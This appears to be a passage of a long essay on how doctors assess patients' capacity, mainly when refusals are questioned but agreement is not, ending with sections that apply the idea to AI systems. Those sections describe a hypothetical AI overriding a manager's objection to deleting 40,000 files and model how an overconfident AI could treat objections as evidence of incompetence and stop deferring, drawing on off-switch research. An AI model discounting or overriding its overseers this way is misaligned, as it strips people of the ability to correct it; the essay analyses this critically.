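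The defence of checking only refusals is weakest when the treatment is optional, when it offers the patient little, or when she would have objected to it earlier in life. Many people do well without an elective ankle operation, and a drug trial may expose a patient to risk mainly for the benefit of others. In England, a woman may have made a valid advance decision refusing blood transfusions for religious reasons. If she later accepts a transfusion while delirious, a doctor who recognises that she lacks capacity must follow the advance decision. But if nobody checks her capacity because she said yes, the doctor will assume she has it and go by what she says now.

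Sometimes the treatment would be the same, but the patient loses something else. Perry, Singh and White audited 50 randomly chosen psychiatric admissions in Coventry and Warwickshire in 2015 (*Capacity Assessment and Information Provision for Voluntary Psychiatric Patients*, 2016). Staff had recorded a capacity assessment for 82% of the 17 patients detained on admission, but only 39% of the 33 informal (voluntary) patients. They had told about 10% of the informal patients what being on the ward would involve, including that staff might not let them leave.

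The admission notes for 7 of the 33 informal patients (21%) contained evidence of what the auditors call "de facto detention", such as an instruction to hold the patient under the Mental Health Act if he tried to leave. These patients may have received the same drugs on the same ward as detained patients, but, like HL in Bournewood Hospital, they had none of the protections that come with detention. The notes don't establish that any of them lacked capacity, but they suggest that staff had already decided what to do if a patient refused, often without recording whether the patient was able to agree.

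When a patient is found to lack capacity, doctors also have more reason to ask relatives about her, and relatives to speak up. All but one of the Dutch interviews were with a relative or friend, mostly a son or daughter. Someone who has known the patient for fifty years may know that she dreads hospitals, which she is unlikely to mention to a surgeon when she is agreeing to treatment.

### Screening, routine forms and mandatory assessment

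Hospitals can use a quick screening test, or a risk factor such as dementia, to decide which patients to assess, provided they apply it to patients who accept treatment as well as those who refuse. That way they don't assess only refusers, and they don't have to interview everybody for 20 minutes.

The one-minute animal-naming test could be used to choose which accepters to assess. Among patients awaiting brain-tumour surgery, 96% of those who lacked capacity and 37% of those who had it scored low. At the same rates, the test would flag 216 of the 225 accepters who lack capacity and about 250 of the 675 who have it. Assessing those 466 people would correctly identify 173 who lack capacity and wrongly label 50 others as incapable. Assessing all 900 would identify 180 and wrongly label 135. Screening first would therefore roughly halve the number of assessments and avoid 85 wrong labels, but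 miss seven more people who lack capacity.

Those numbers are optimistic because borderline patients are likely to do badly on both tests, so screening would prevent fewer wrong labels. A test that works for patients with brain tumours may also miss someone who has delusions and an excellent memory. Screening avoids few assessments where almost everyone fails. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study of older people with fractures in which 35% tested positive for cognitive impairment and another 44% couldn't complete the test. A hospital that followed up both groups would assess nearly four patients in five.

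After the 2015 audit, the Coventry and Warwickshire trust had admitting clinicians use a routine form to confirm that every informal patient had capacity to consent to admission and had received enough information. Perry, Ayadurai and colleagues (2018), in *Use of a proforma to aid in reducing coercion into informal admission*, audited 100 sets of notes in each of the next two years. The share of notes recording a capacity assessment rose from 39% in 2015 to 60% in 2017, and the share recording that patients had been given information rose from 9% to 45%. Detention within 72 hours of admission fell from 32% to 7%.

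The fall in detentions is striking, but there was no comparison group, and the starting figure is uncertain. The original audit found that 8 of the 33 informal patients (24%) were detained within 72 hours. The form might have spared some patients from being talked into an admission they didn't want. It might also have led staff to detain some patients on arrival instead of a day later, which would lower the figure without reducing the number of people detained. A completed form shows that somebody considered capacity, but it doesn't show whether they judged it correctly.

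Even with the form, four in ten patients had no recorded assessment. Staff were significantly less likely to record capacity and information for patients under 26, so they may still choose whom to ask even when a form is meant for everyone.

Some rules require an assessment for a particular decision, whether the patient agrees or refuses. *Informed Consent Procedure for Research Including Patients with Parkinson's Disease* describes a procedure in which the assessing doctor can conclude at any stage of the consent process that a patient lacks capacity. Ideally, this doctor is not the one running the study, who has an interest in the patient agreeing. A representative may be able to consent for a patient who lacks capacity, but a patient who actively refuses is left out of the study regardless. The procedure therefore checks agreement and respects refusal, whereas most wards accept agreement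 without checking it and may overrule a refusal. The difference makes sense because nobody needs to be in a study in the way they may need an operation.

Similar caution applies to electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression and some other illnesses by passing a current through the brain to cause a seizure. Under the Mental Health Act in England and Wales, a detained adult's agreement is enough only if a doctor or other approved clinician certifies that the patient is able to consent. The Irish Bill would let doctors give an incapable patient some urgent treatments while a substitute decision-maker or court order was being arranged, but Kelly notes that electroconvulsive therapy isn't one of them. A finding of incapacity would therefore stop the therapy, at least for a while, even if the patient had agreed to it.

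In assisted dying, a doctor prescribes drugs that a terminally ill patient can take to end her life. American states differ on when the patient's decision-making capacity must be evaluated. New York's law took effect on 5 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New York Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect* (2026). The New York State Education Department's *MAID Mental Health Professional Guidance* says that a psychiatrist or psychologist must evaluate every patient's capacity. An amending bill on the New York State Senate's website removes the words "if applicable" from a reference to the professional who does the evaluation. New Jersey requires this evaluation only if a physician has questions about the patient's capacity, according to Columbia University's *Medical Aid in Dying Enacted in New York State*. New Jersey's rule will miss a patient whose incapacity the physician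 doesn't notice, as will any policy that requires an evaluation only when someone doubts the patient's capacity.

Mandatory assessment needs enough assessors. According to the Hawaii Department of Health's *2023 Our Care, Our Choice Act (OCOCA) Annual Report* (2024), Hawaii also requires patients to satisfy a third professional, as well as two other providers, before making their written request. The department's *2025 Our Care, Our Choice Act (OCOCA) Annual Report* (2026) lists 17 of these professionals who carried out capacity evaluations in 2025: 14 on Oahu, two on Maui and one on Hawaii Island. A dying patient on Kauai would therefore have had to find one elsewhere.

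Assessing everyone can also weaken the presumption of capacity. Price, McCormack and colleagues (2014), in *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide*, analysed what experts told a British commission on assisted dying. All who discussed capacity thought it an important safeguard, and the commission recommended assessing every patient who asked. But of the 33 oral submissions that touched on capacity, only five clearly said that it should be presumed. Price and colleagues saw a drift towards presuming incapacity, with patients having to prove that they could decide. (Two of them had themselves urged the commission to be cautious about relying on capacity as a safeguard.)

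The drift isn't inevitable, because a hospital can assess every patient and still presume that she has capacity when the evidence is unclear. But that presumption doesn't settle how much ability assessors should require. Price and colleagues cite a survey of American forensic psychiatrists in which those with ethical objections to assisted suicide recommended a higher threshold for competence than the others did. A law that sends every patient to an assessor will send some of them to psychiatrists who think like that.

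## Whether refusing should require more capacity than accepting

Many medical ethicists defend a risk-relative standard, which supports psychiatrists who set a higher threshold for assisted suicide. Under this standard, a riskier choice requires more ability from the patient, or more certainty from the doctor that the patient is able to decide. Refusing a recommended treatment is often riskier than accepting it, so if the standard is sound, doctors might be right to doubt a patient's capacity when she refuses but not when she agrees.

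### Three asymmetries

Doctors can treat refusal more strictly than acceptance in three ways. They can assess only the patients who refuse, as when a doctor calls a psychiatrist only if a patient refuses an operation. They can require more evidence of capacity from those who refuse, as when a psychiatrist sees every patient but wants a second interview before honoring a refusal. They can also require more ability, as when a psychiatrist would let a patient with a poor grasp of the operation accept it but not refuse it.

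Someone can defend one of these asymmetries and reject the others. Staff at a hospital with a single psychiatrist might ask her to assess only patients who refuse treatment, because her time is limited, while believing that accepting and refusing require the same capacity.

Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, distinguishes six asymmetries between consent and refusal, and thinks that ethicists who seem to disagree are often discussing different ones. In many jurisdictions, for instance, adolescents may consent to treatment but can't always refuse it. John Harris, a philosopher, called it "palpable nonsense" to think that a child could be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Neil Manson defended the legal rule by arguing that adolescents share the power to consent with others, an argument that doesn't appeal to competence. Lawlor points out that Harris and Manson can both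 be right. Manson's argument doesn't help much with adults, though, because they don't normally share this power with anyone.

### The case for a risk-relative standard

Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977), in *Tests of competency to consent to treatment*, observed that the circumstances in which someone questions a patient's competence determine which parts of the tests get stressed. Their table crosses the balance of risk and benefit with the patient's choice. *Is your patient making the ‘wrong’ treatment choice?* (2006), a guide from a hospital psychiatry service, develops their idea by rating risk and benefit separately. It gives three cases:

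| Patient and treatment | Threshold to accept | Threshold to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 25 with an injured oesophagus, feeding tube (low risk, high benefit) | Low | High |
| Woman of 59 with advanced breast cancer, surgery, chemotherapy and an experimental drug (high risk, probably high benefit) | Medium | Medium |
| Man of 95 with heart failure, liver transplant (high risk, low benefit) | High | Low |

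The guide's "thresholds" could refer to how much ability a patient needs or to how much evidence of that ability an evaluator needs. The guide says that a patient who refuses the feeding tube must meet a stringent threshold and have a rigorous evaluation, as if these were the same requirement. Much of the later dispute is about whether they are the same.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022), a review of 41 publications, dates the start of serious debate about the standard among philosophers and doctors to 1984. That year, Drane argued that an assessment should avoid two errors: preventing a competent person from deciding, and failing to protect an incompetent person from a harmful decision. The second error becomes worse as the danger grows, so he wanted the standard to rise with the danger.

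In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1986) defended a similar view as the best balance between a patient's self-determination and her well-being. They accepted that a patient who is competent to consent to a treatment may not be competent to refuse it, and vice versa. They thought a refusal raises a question about competence that acceptance doesn't, because doctors' recommendations serve patients' interests more often than not. In their view, a doctor can presume that a refusal is against the patient's interests unless the facts of the case contradict this.

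Den Hartogh, a later defender of the standard, challenges its critics to say where a fixed threshold should be. If ability comes in degrees and risk doesn't determine how much is enough, something else has to. The challenge is fair, but Parker had already complained that supporters of a variable threshold hardly ever describe the higher standard. A variable threshold might also lower agreement, because two assessors would have to agree about the risk as well as the patient's ability, and taking risk into account didn't settle the Maudsley raters' last two disagreements.

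The English Court of Appeal also endorsed the standard in *Re T*, a case about refusing treatment, when it held that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. Twenty-two of the publications in Berens and Kim's review support a threshold of ability that varies with risk, 12 support varying only the evidence required, and seven support neither. Several writers appear two or three times, so these figures don't show how many writers hold each view. The categories are also rough. Berens and Kim count Lawlor among those who would vary only the evidence, although he defends a variable threshold as well.

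### One decision and two verdicts

Suppose Mr Dunn, who is 70, has a strangulated hernia. He will probably recover if he has an operation, and will die within days if he doesn't. An infection has left him slightly confused. He can say what is wrong and what will happen without surgery, but he loses track when he tries to compare a few weeks of recovery with dying. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, his ability to decide is 6. The hospital requires a score of at least 4 to accept a life-saving operation and at least 8 to refuse one.

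The patient's ability stays at 6 all day. In the morning he accepts treatment, and the hospital finds that he has capacity. At noon he refuses, for reasons about as muddled as those he gave for accepting, and now he lacks capacity. If he accepts again in the afternoon, he will have it again.

Critics of the standard find this result incoherent. Culver and Gert argue that a patient who understands what matters for consent also understands what matters for refusal, and their argument applies directly to Mr Dunn. He faces one decision, whether to have the operation, and either answer depends on his understanding of what surgery involves and what will happen without it. If an assessor has to hear his answer before she can judge his capacity, she is not measuring his ability to decide.

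Brock replied that consent and refusal are separate choices that come from different reasoning, since the same reasoning would have led to the same choice. That is true of the reasoning a patient does on a given day, but capacity is the ability to reason about the decision, and a person can use the same ability to reach either conclusion. A refusal may reveal a problem that acceptance would have hidden, such as a delusion that the surgeon is an impostor. But the patient had that delusion before he refused, and it would have undermined his consent too.

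Ian Wilks gives a better reply, which Lawlor develops. Wilks accepts that a patient is equally able to say yes and no, but he thinks we may require more of that ability before we let the patient say no. An acrobat of middling skill may be competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one, though she is equally skilled in both cases.

Manson objected that the net creates two different tasks, whereas a patient has one decision to make. Lawlor therefore uses an example with only one decision, from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard in which an inquisition offers its prisoners cake or death. Almost anyone can make this decision, but choosing death by mistake would be terrible. Lawlor sees nothing incoherent in requiring more competence from a prisoner who chooses death than from one who chooses cake.

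Lawlor then imagines a prisoner who is still learning English and doesn't know the word "death". He picks death over cake because it might be less fattening. Lawlor says he wouldn't be competent to decide even if he picked cake, because he doesn't understand the question. We may still give him the cake if he picks it, because it doesn't matter much whether he was competent. I find this a much more convincing explanation for giving him the cake than the idea that choosing cake requires less competence, and it makes the lower threshold unnecessary.

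Supporters of the standard could instead say that "competent" means "entitled to decide". *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends risk-sensitive competence as a way of distributing decision-making authority, and risk may well matter to who should have it. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "competent" means. Berens and Kim found that a variable threshold was supported by 16 of the 17 publications that let factors outside the patient help determine competence, but by none of the nine that treated competence purely as a matter of the patient's abilities.

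The choice of word has practical effects, though. If Mr Dunn's notes record that he lacked capacity, the next doctor will probably think he couldn't understand or weigh the decision. She won't suspect that he did well enough in the assessment to have been allowed to agree.

Culver and Gert prefer to separate the two questions. They hold that incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient for overruling a refusal, and that doctors should openly acknowledge a few exceptions to the rule against overruling competent patients. They argue that this would protect patients' autonomy better than a rule that is absolute only in name. Acknowledged exceptions would at least oblige the doctor to defend her decision to overrule a patient. But they would also permit her to overrule someone like C, the Broadmoor patient who kept his foot, if his case counted as one of them. A patient may prefer an absolute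 rule, even if doctors sometimes bend it, to one with official exceptions.

### Whose view of the risk counts

A risk-relative standard requires someone, usually a doctor, to judge how risky each choice is. Wicclair warned that people who think danger justifies overruling patients may set the standard so high that nobody can meet it. A doctor could then honestly say she never overrules a competent patient, because she would classify any patient she wanted to overrule as incompetent.

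Brock answered that this would follow only if the doctor's disapproval were enough to establish incompetence, but he thought the patient must also have impaired abilities. Under this requirement, C's doctors couldn't have found him incompetent just because of his 15% chance of survival. But it offers little protection to someone like Mr Dunn, whose abilities are impaired but perhaps adequate, because the level of risk then decides whether he is found competent.

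The risk also depends on what the patient values. Rosaria Candura preferred dying to living as an invalid, so for her the amputation may have been the riskier choice. If assessors measure risk by the patient's values, refusing won't always require more capacity than accepting. They also have to decide whether those values are the patient's own or come from depression, which is part of what the capacity assessment is supposed to find out. Assessors can avoid this circularity by ignoring the patient's values, but then they have to assume what a sensible person would want.

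In Berens and Kim's review, 12 of the 15 publications that mainly used an objective idea of well-being supported a variable threshold, compared with only two of the six that mainly used the patient's own idea of well-being. One would expect this pattern if the case for a variable threshold depends on treating some outcomes as bad for everyone.

Wicclair also worried that the standard could fall so low for patients who agree with their doctors that they would pass whatever their mental state. This worry has received less attention in practice. Any threshold that requires some understanding of the decision would have ruled out Darrell Burch's signature, because he thought he was in heaven when he signed.

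### More evidence or more ability

Many critics of a variable threshold still think risk matters. They would keep the required ability the same and ask for stronger evidence of it when a mistake would do more harm. None of the critical publications in Berens and Kim's review contains an argument against this view.

Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, distinguishes the *true standard* of competence from the *test* doctors use. The true standard is the level of competence a person needs for her decision to be autonomous, and doctors can't choose it. The test is the performance they require before they treat her decision as autonomous, and they can make it harder or easier. A harder test wrongly fails more competent patients, and an easier one wrongly passes more incompetent patients.

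Douglas concludes that the test of capacity should be harder to pass for patients who refuse treatment than for those who accept it, even if both decisions require the same capacity. His reason is that a patient wrongly judged to have capacity will usually miss a treatment that was good for her if she refuses, but receive one if she accepts. This argument depends on the offered treatments usually being in patients' interests and on doctors being fairly good at judging whether they are.

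Brudney and Siegler reach a similar position from the presumption that patients have capacity. A riskier choice gives the doctor more reason to consider whether the presumption holds, so she may investigate a refusal but not an acceptance. Den Hartogh accepts that only a refusal may give her reason to investigate, but adds that if she finds the patient can't decide, the patient's consent would have been invalid too.

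*Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also starts from the presumption of capacity and combines it with the idea of what a reasonable person would do. One way to see how this could work is to treat a surprising choice as evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients lack capacity, and that 20% of them refuse a certain life-saving operation, compared with 2% of patients who have capacity. Then the share of refusers who lack capacity is

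$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 53\%$$

Among patients who accept, about 8% lack capacity. A doctor has good reason to ask more questions after a refusal, and doing so doesn't raise the level of ability she requires. But a refusal is informative because capable people rarely give that answer. If capable 95-year-olds rarely accept a liver transplant and incapable ones often do, then accepting one is also a reason to doubt capacity.

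Gita Cale had earlier distinguished testing capacity less carefully from lowering the standard for it. Wilks denied that the difference was real, arguing that a teacher who sets an easier exam is lowering the standard for a grade.

Wilks is right about a single exam. Return to the invented scale, and suppose that a score of 5 is enough for either answer, but that each interview measures ability with a standard error of 1 point. The hospital wants to be 90% sure that a refuser has enough ability and only 10% sure that an accepter does. If the interviewers know nothing else about the patient and average $n$ independent interviews, the pass marks are

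$$5 + \frac{1.28}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ to refuse, and } 5 - \frac{1.28}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ to accept}$$

With one interview, the marks are 6.3 for refusing and 3.7 for accepting, so if Mr Dunn scores 6, he may accept the operation but not refuse it. From that result alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the hospital was demanding more evidence or more ability for a refusal. With four interviews, the marks are 5.6 and 4.4, so if he still averages 6, he may do either. Under the earlier rule, which required an ability of 8 to refuse, he couldn't refuse with an average of 6, however many interviews he had.

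The two views therefore differ in whether better evidence of capacity can get the patient's refusal accepted. A doctor who claims to want more certainty should be willing to seek it, such as by treating the infection or explaining the operation again, and to accept the refusal if the patient's answers are good enough. This difference matters most for patients whose capacity is borderline.

On Douglas's account, some of the gap remains. Doctors are uncertain about how well a patient reasons and about how much reasoning an autonomous decision requires. Further interviews reduce only the first uncertainty. If nobody knows whether the true standard is 5 or 7, Mr Dunn's refusal and his consent will both remain doubtful even after his reasoning is measured perfectly.

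### The dispute since 2022

*Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker, 2022) defends the claim that a risky choice doesn't require a higher standard of competence. The three had already defended this claim that year in a reply to Lawlor. According to Douglas's summary of the reply, they argued that intuitions about acrobats may confuse competence with safety, since a net makes a fall less harmful without making the acrobat any better at walking the tightrope.

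They also asked why risk should affect the required ability. They could accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a more difficult decision needs more ability. But some risky decisions are easy, such as a choice between cake and death, and some safe ones are hard. Difficulty also can't explain why accepting and refusing should have different thresholds, because the patient is making the same decision whichever answer he gives.

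Douglas thinks that Pickering and colleagues and their critic Lawlor may each be partly right, because the true standard for capacity could stay fixed while the test for it varies. This seems to me the best resolution so far, though it doesn't justify the claim that Mr Dunn has one level of capacity for accepting and another for refusing. Pickering and colleagues kept their position in their second article, which answered a different critic, Gray. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, would go further and abandon the concept.

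In *Contentment is not consent*, a response to the UK Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on deprivation of liberty, Wells (2026) argues that consent is a legal power that only someone with capacity can exercise. A patient's consent makes lawful a surgeon's incision that would otherwise be a battery. Refusal changes nothing, because the surgeon already had no permission. One could conclude that accepting needs capacity *more* than refusing does.

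That would go too far for medical treatment. When an incapable patient refuses, the law may still allow doctors to treat her in her best interests, so her capacity matters whether she accepts or refuses. But Wells's account exposes a weakness in the usual defence of trusting agreement. Under the code of practice to the Mental Health Act, which Wells quotes, a patient without capacity can't consent even by actively seeking treatment. Doctors may treat her only if someone has properly judged the treatment to be in her interests, and her cooperation can't replace that judgment.

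### Accepting a risky treatment

The argument about evidence survives the objections best, and it can justify asking more questions of some patients than of others. To see which patients, let $p$ be the probability that the patient has capacity, $H$ the harm of following her choice if she lacks it, and $W$ the wrong of overruling her if she has it. Following her choice has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)H < pW$, or

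$$p > \frac{H}{H + W}$$

For the young man who needs a feeding tube, following an incapable refusal might be four times as bad as overruling a capable one, so the doctor should be at least 80% sure of his capacity before accepting his refusal. If he agrees to the tube, following an incapable choice might be only a tenth as bad as overruling a capable one, so 9% would be enough. These figures are reversed for the 95-year-old considering a liver transplant. The doctor should be 80% sure of his capacity before relying on his consent, but 9% would be enough for his refusal.

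The ratios are invented, but in the formula the required certainty depends on the harm, not on whether the patient says yes or no. Suppose that a quarter of the patients accepting some treatment lack capacity, as in the Nagoya survey. Before asking any questions, the doctor can be 75% sure that a patient who says yes has capacity. That is more than enough for a safe and useful treatment, and it is enough when $H$ and $W$ are equal, which requires only 50%. It isn't enough when the treatment is so dangerous that accepting a yes from a patient who lacks capacity would be four times as bad as overruling a patient who has it, which requires 80%. The doctor would then need to check the patient's understanding, but the shortfall wouldn't entitle her to overrule the patient, whom the law still presumes to have capacity.

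In Wilks's example, a hospital nurse offers treatment to a 76-year-old man. If he accepts, the staff make no special effort to assess his capacity, but if he refuses, they go to great lengths to assess it. Lawlor rightly finds this practice coherent, and notes that the staff could even explain it to the man in advance without deceiving him. Whether it is justified depends on the treatment, which the example doesn't specify. It would be reasonable for a course of antibiotics. But if the treatment were a transplant with little chance of helping, a risk-relative standard would require the staff to make a special effort to assess him when he accepted.

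The doctor who recommends a treatment usually also judges its risks and benefits, and she would hardly recommend it if she thought the balance was bad. She therefore sees almost every acceptance as the safe choice and almost every refusal as the dangerous one. A rule meant to set a higher standard for riskier choices then sets a higher standard for disagreeing with her, and she can follow it conscientiously for years without assessing any patient who accepts. To avoid this, someone other than the treating doctor could rate the risks, or the hospital could list in advance the treatments for which it checks every patient's understanding. An old man who agrees to a liver transplant might then be assessed even though his surgeon supports his decision.

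## Why an AI might doubt its principals only when they disagree

An AI system can end up in the treating doctor's position, both recommending a course of action and judging whether the person who objects is fit to decide. That person may be one of the AI's principals, the people and organisations it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. Suppose an AI that runs a company's computer systems recommends deleting 40,000 old files and asks Ms Reid, the operations manager, for approval. If she approves, it deletes them. If she objects, it notices that she is tired and doesn't seem to know what the files contain. An AI with the power to set aside an incompetent principal's objection might then delete them anyway. She would have been just as tired if she had approved, but the AI would have had no reason to check whether she was fit to decide.

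Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also compare an AI to a doctor. Dr Betty is confident that Allan, who is bedridden but alert, should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him, and she expects him to say no. She has to accept his answer rather than slip the drug in with his other medication. Critch and Krueger want research on AI systems that defer to people in this way, even when a system can predict people's later preferences better than they can. Because Allan is alert, the example doesn't cover what Betty should do if she doubts that he can decide. Critch and Krueger don't apply the example to selective questioning, so doing so is an inference.

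### Where the parallel fails

Doctors have a settled list of abilities to assess, even if they often apply it badly. Nobody has an equivalent test of whether a manager is competent to decide what happens to old files. An AI would have to make one up, and if it did so only after the manager objected, it could easily choose one she would fail.

Patients can also go to court. Rosaria Candura and KK each had an independent judge who disagreed with the professionals. Ms Reid could complain to the AI's developer, but by then the files would be gone. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people and machines don't fit together easily because machines work so much faster.

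A patient decides about her own body, but Ms Reid's decision affects customers and colleagues, and she is only one of several people the AI answers to. Her right to the final say comes from her job, so the case for letting her make a bad decision is weaker than for a patient. But having several principals gives the AI more ways to get permission. If a colleague wants the files deleted, the AI can get permission just by doubting Ms Reid's judgment and trusting his.

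The AI's judgment may be flawed in ways it can't detect. This is true of doctors too, but a second doctor with different training may notice what the first one missed. A second copy of the same model will probably make the same mistake. If thousands of companies use that model, it may misjudge managers at all of them.

### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose an AI and a human answer the same yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the share of disagreements in which the AI is right is

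$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 69\%$$

An AI that is right nine times out of ten is therefore wrong in almost a third of its disagreements with a less accurate human. If it wrongly believes that it is right 98% of the time, it will calculate

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.2}{0.98 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.196}{0.212} \approx 92\%$$

The AI has overestimated its general accuracy by 8 percentage points and its accuracy in disagreements by 23. Given its true accuracy in disagreements, it should defer whenever wrongly overriding the human is more than 2.25 times as bad as wrongly deferring, but because of its overestimate, it would defer only if wrongly overriding were more than 12 times as bad.

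The AI could notice its mistake, because it expects to disagree with the human on 21 questions in 100 and actually disagrees on 26. But it can also explain the extra disagreements by deciding that she is less reliable than it thought. If it still assumes that it is right 98% of the time, it will infer from the 26 disagreements that she is right only 75% of the time. It will then conclude that it is right in 94% of their disagreements and become more willing to overrule her, even though the extra disagreements are evidence that it is less reliable than it thinks.

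These accuracies are invented, but close to some real ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and people recruited online judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority view of the human raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was correct on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. If the AI's errors on those sentences were independent of the human majority's, the AI would be right in only 38% of their disagreements. So an AI's overall record may be a poor guide to who is right in a particular dispute.

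### Mistakes that never cause a disagreement

If an AI and a human both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they will agree, as two doctors judging capacity would. In the next table, the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%, and only the number of mistakes they share changes.

| Per 100 questions | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Human shares all the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
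| Both right | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Only the human right | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| AI right when they disagree | 69% | 78% | 100% |
| Wrong when they agree | 3% | 7% | 11% |

If the human gives the same wrong answer every time the AI is wrong, the AI is right whenever they disagree. An auditor who reviewed only the disagreements would find no mistakes by the AI, even if it got ten of every 100 answers wrong. A hospital has the same problem if it calculates the accuracy of its capacity judgments only from patients who refuse treatment.

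An AI and its principal are likely to share some errors, because AI models learn from what people write, and a busy manager may know about the files only from the AI's summary. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. If Ms Reid approves the deletion after reading only the AI's argument for it, her approval adds little evidence that the argument is right.

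### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has a reason to let a human stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action will help or harm her.

If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she permits the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. The robot can be 99% confident in its proposal and still gain from waiting, because she will stop the action in the 1% of cases where the proposal is wrong.

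Human error changes this. Suppose the robot puts probability $q$ on the action being worth 10 to the human and $1-q$ on it costing her 40, and suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Provided that $q$ is at least 80%, so that acting is no worse than switching off, waiting is better than acting at once when

$$e < \frac{40(1-q)}{10q + 40(1-q)}$$

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Waits only if the human errs less often than |
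|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | never waits if she can err at all |

The human in this example errs equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic one, who makes most of her mistakes when little depends on them. They also assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The robot's incentive to wait is then

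$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how quickly the human's chance of permitting an action rises with its value to her, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices follow her interests closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. Two later papers, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also find that an AI must be uncertain to defer to a fallible human.

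Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence will let people switch it off but isn't much use. They also think some people shouldn't be able to switch a robot off, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car.

### Inferring incompetence from an objection

In the off-switch game, the robot already knows how error-prone the human is. A real AI would have to estimate this, and the human's objections are the most obvious evidence. The next calculation is an extension of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't make.

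Suppose the AI is 95% confident in each recommendation, with the same payoffs as before. It thinks there is a 90% chance that Ms Reid is competent and errs 10% of the time, and a 10% chance that she does no better than a coin toss. Her expected error rate is 14%, below the 17% limit, so the AI asks her. She objects. In the AI's view, a competent manager would object only 14% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so the probability that she is incompetent rises to

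$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.14} \approx 28\%$$

The AI would still respect this objection, since it has also become less confident about the deletion. But Ms Reid's expected error rate is now 21%, so the next time the AI is equally confident in a recommendation, it will act without asking her. If she had approved, the probability that she was incompetent would have fallen to 6%.

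The AI may never find out whether her objection was right, because nobody learns what would have happened if it had deleted the files, but it treats her objection as evidence that she is incompetent either way. Suppose the AI's recommendations about old files are usually wrong because of a flaw it can't detect. A competent manager will object to most of them, so the worse the AI's judgment is, the faster it loses its reason to defer to her. If it keeps asking and she objects three times in a row, it will put the chance that she is incompetent at 84%.

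An AI that was only 80% confident would be much safer. It would put the chance that she was incompetent at 18% after one objection, and it would keep consulting anyone who was right more than half the time. The danger comes from combining overconfidence with treating objections as a test of competence.

### A wrong model of what people value

An objection can also look irrational because the AI doesn't know about something the person cares about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much she values different features of an outcome, then either obeys her or does what is best according to its estimate. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best robot does better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying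 her. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her.

This advantage can disappear when the model leaves out features that matter to her. In simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

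Imagine a delivery robot that knows about time and battery charge but not about noise. Its owner keeps sending it the long way round at night so that it won't wake the neighbours, and to the robot her orders look like mistakes. The professionals who assessed KK made a similar mistake about her wish to go home. (Milli and colleagues don't discuss capacity, so the comparison is an inference.)

One proposed check has the robot look for faults in its own model before it starts disobeying. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the ordered action comes out best under the fitted model. A model with the right features can nearly always be fitted to a single order. If the fit often fails, the robot infers that its model is missing something and goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without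 the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

The check relies on maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. Another advantage of this method is that the robot acts the same way however rational it assumes the human to be, so it doesn't need to estimate her competence. But the proof assumes that her mistakes follow a simple random pattern, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes don't.

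### The case for overriding

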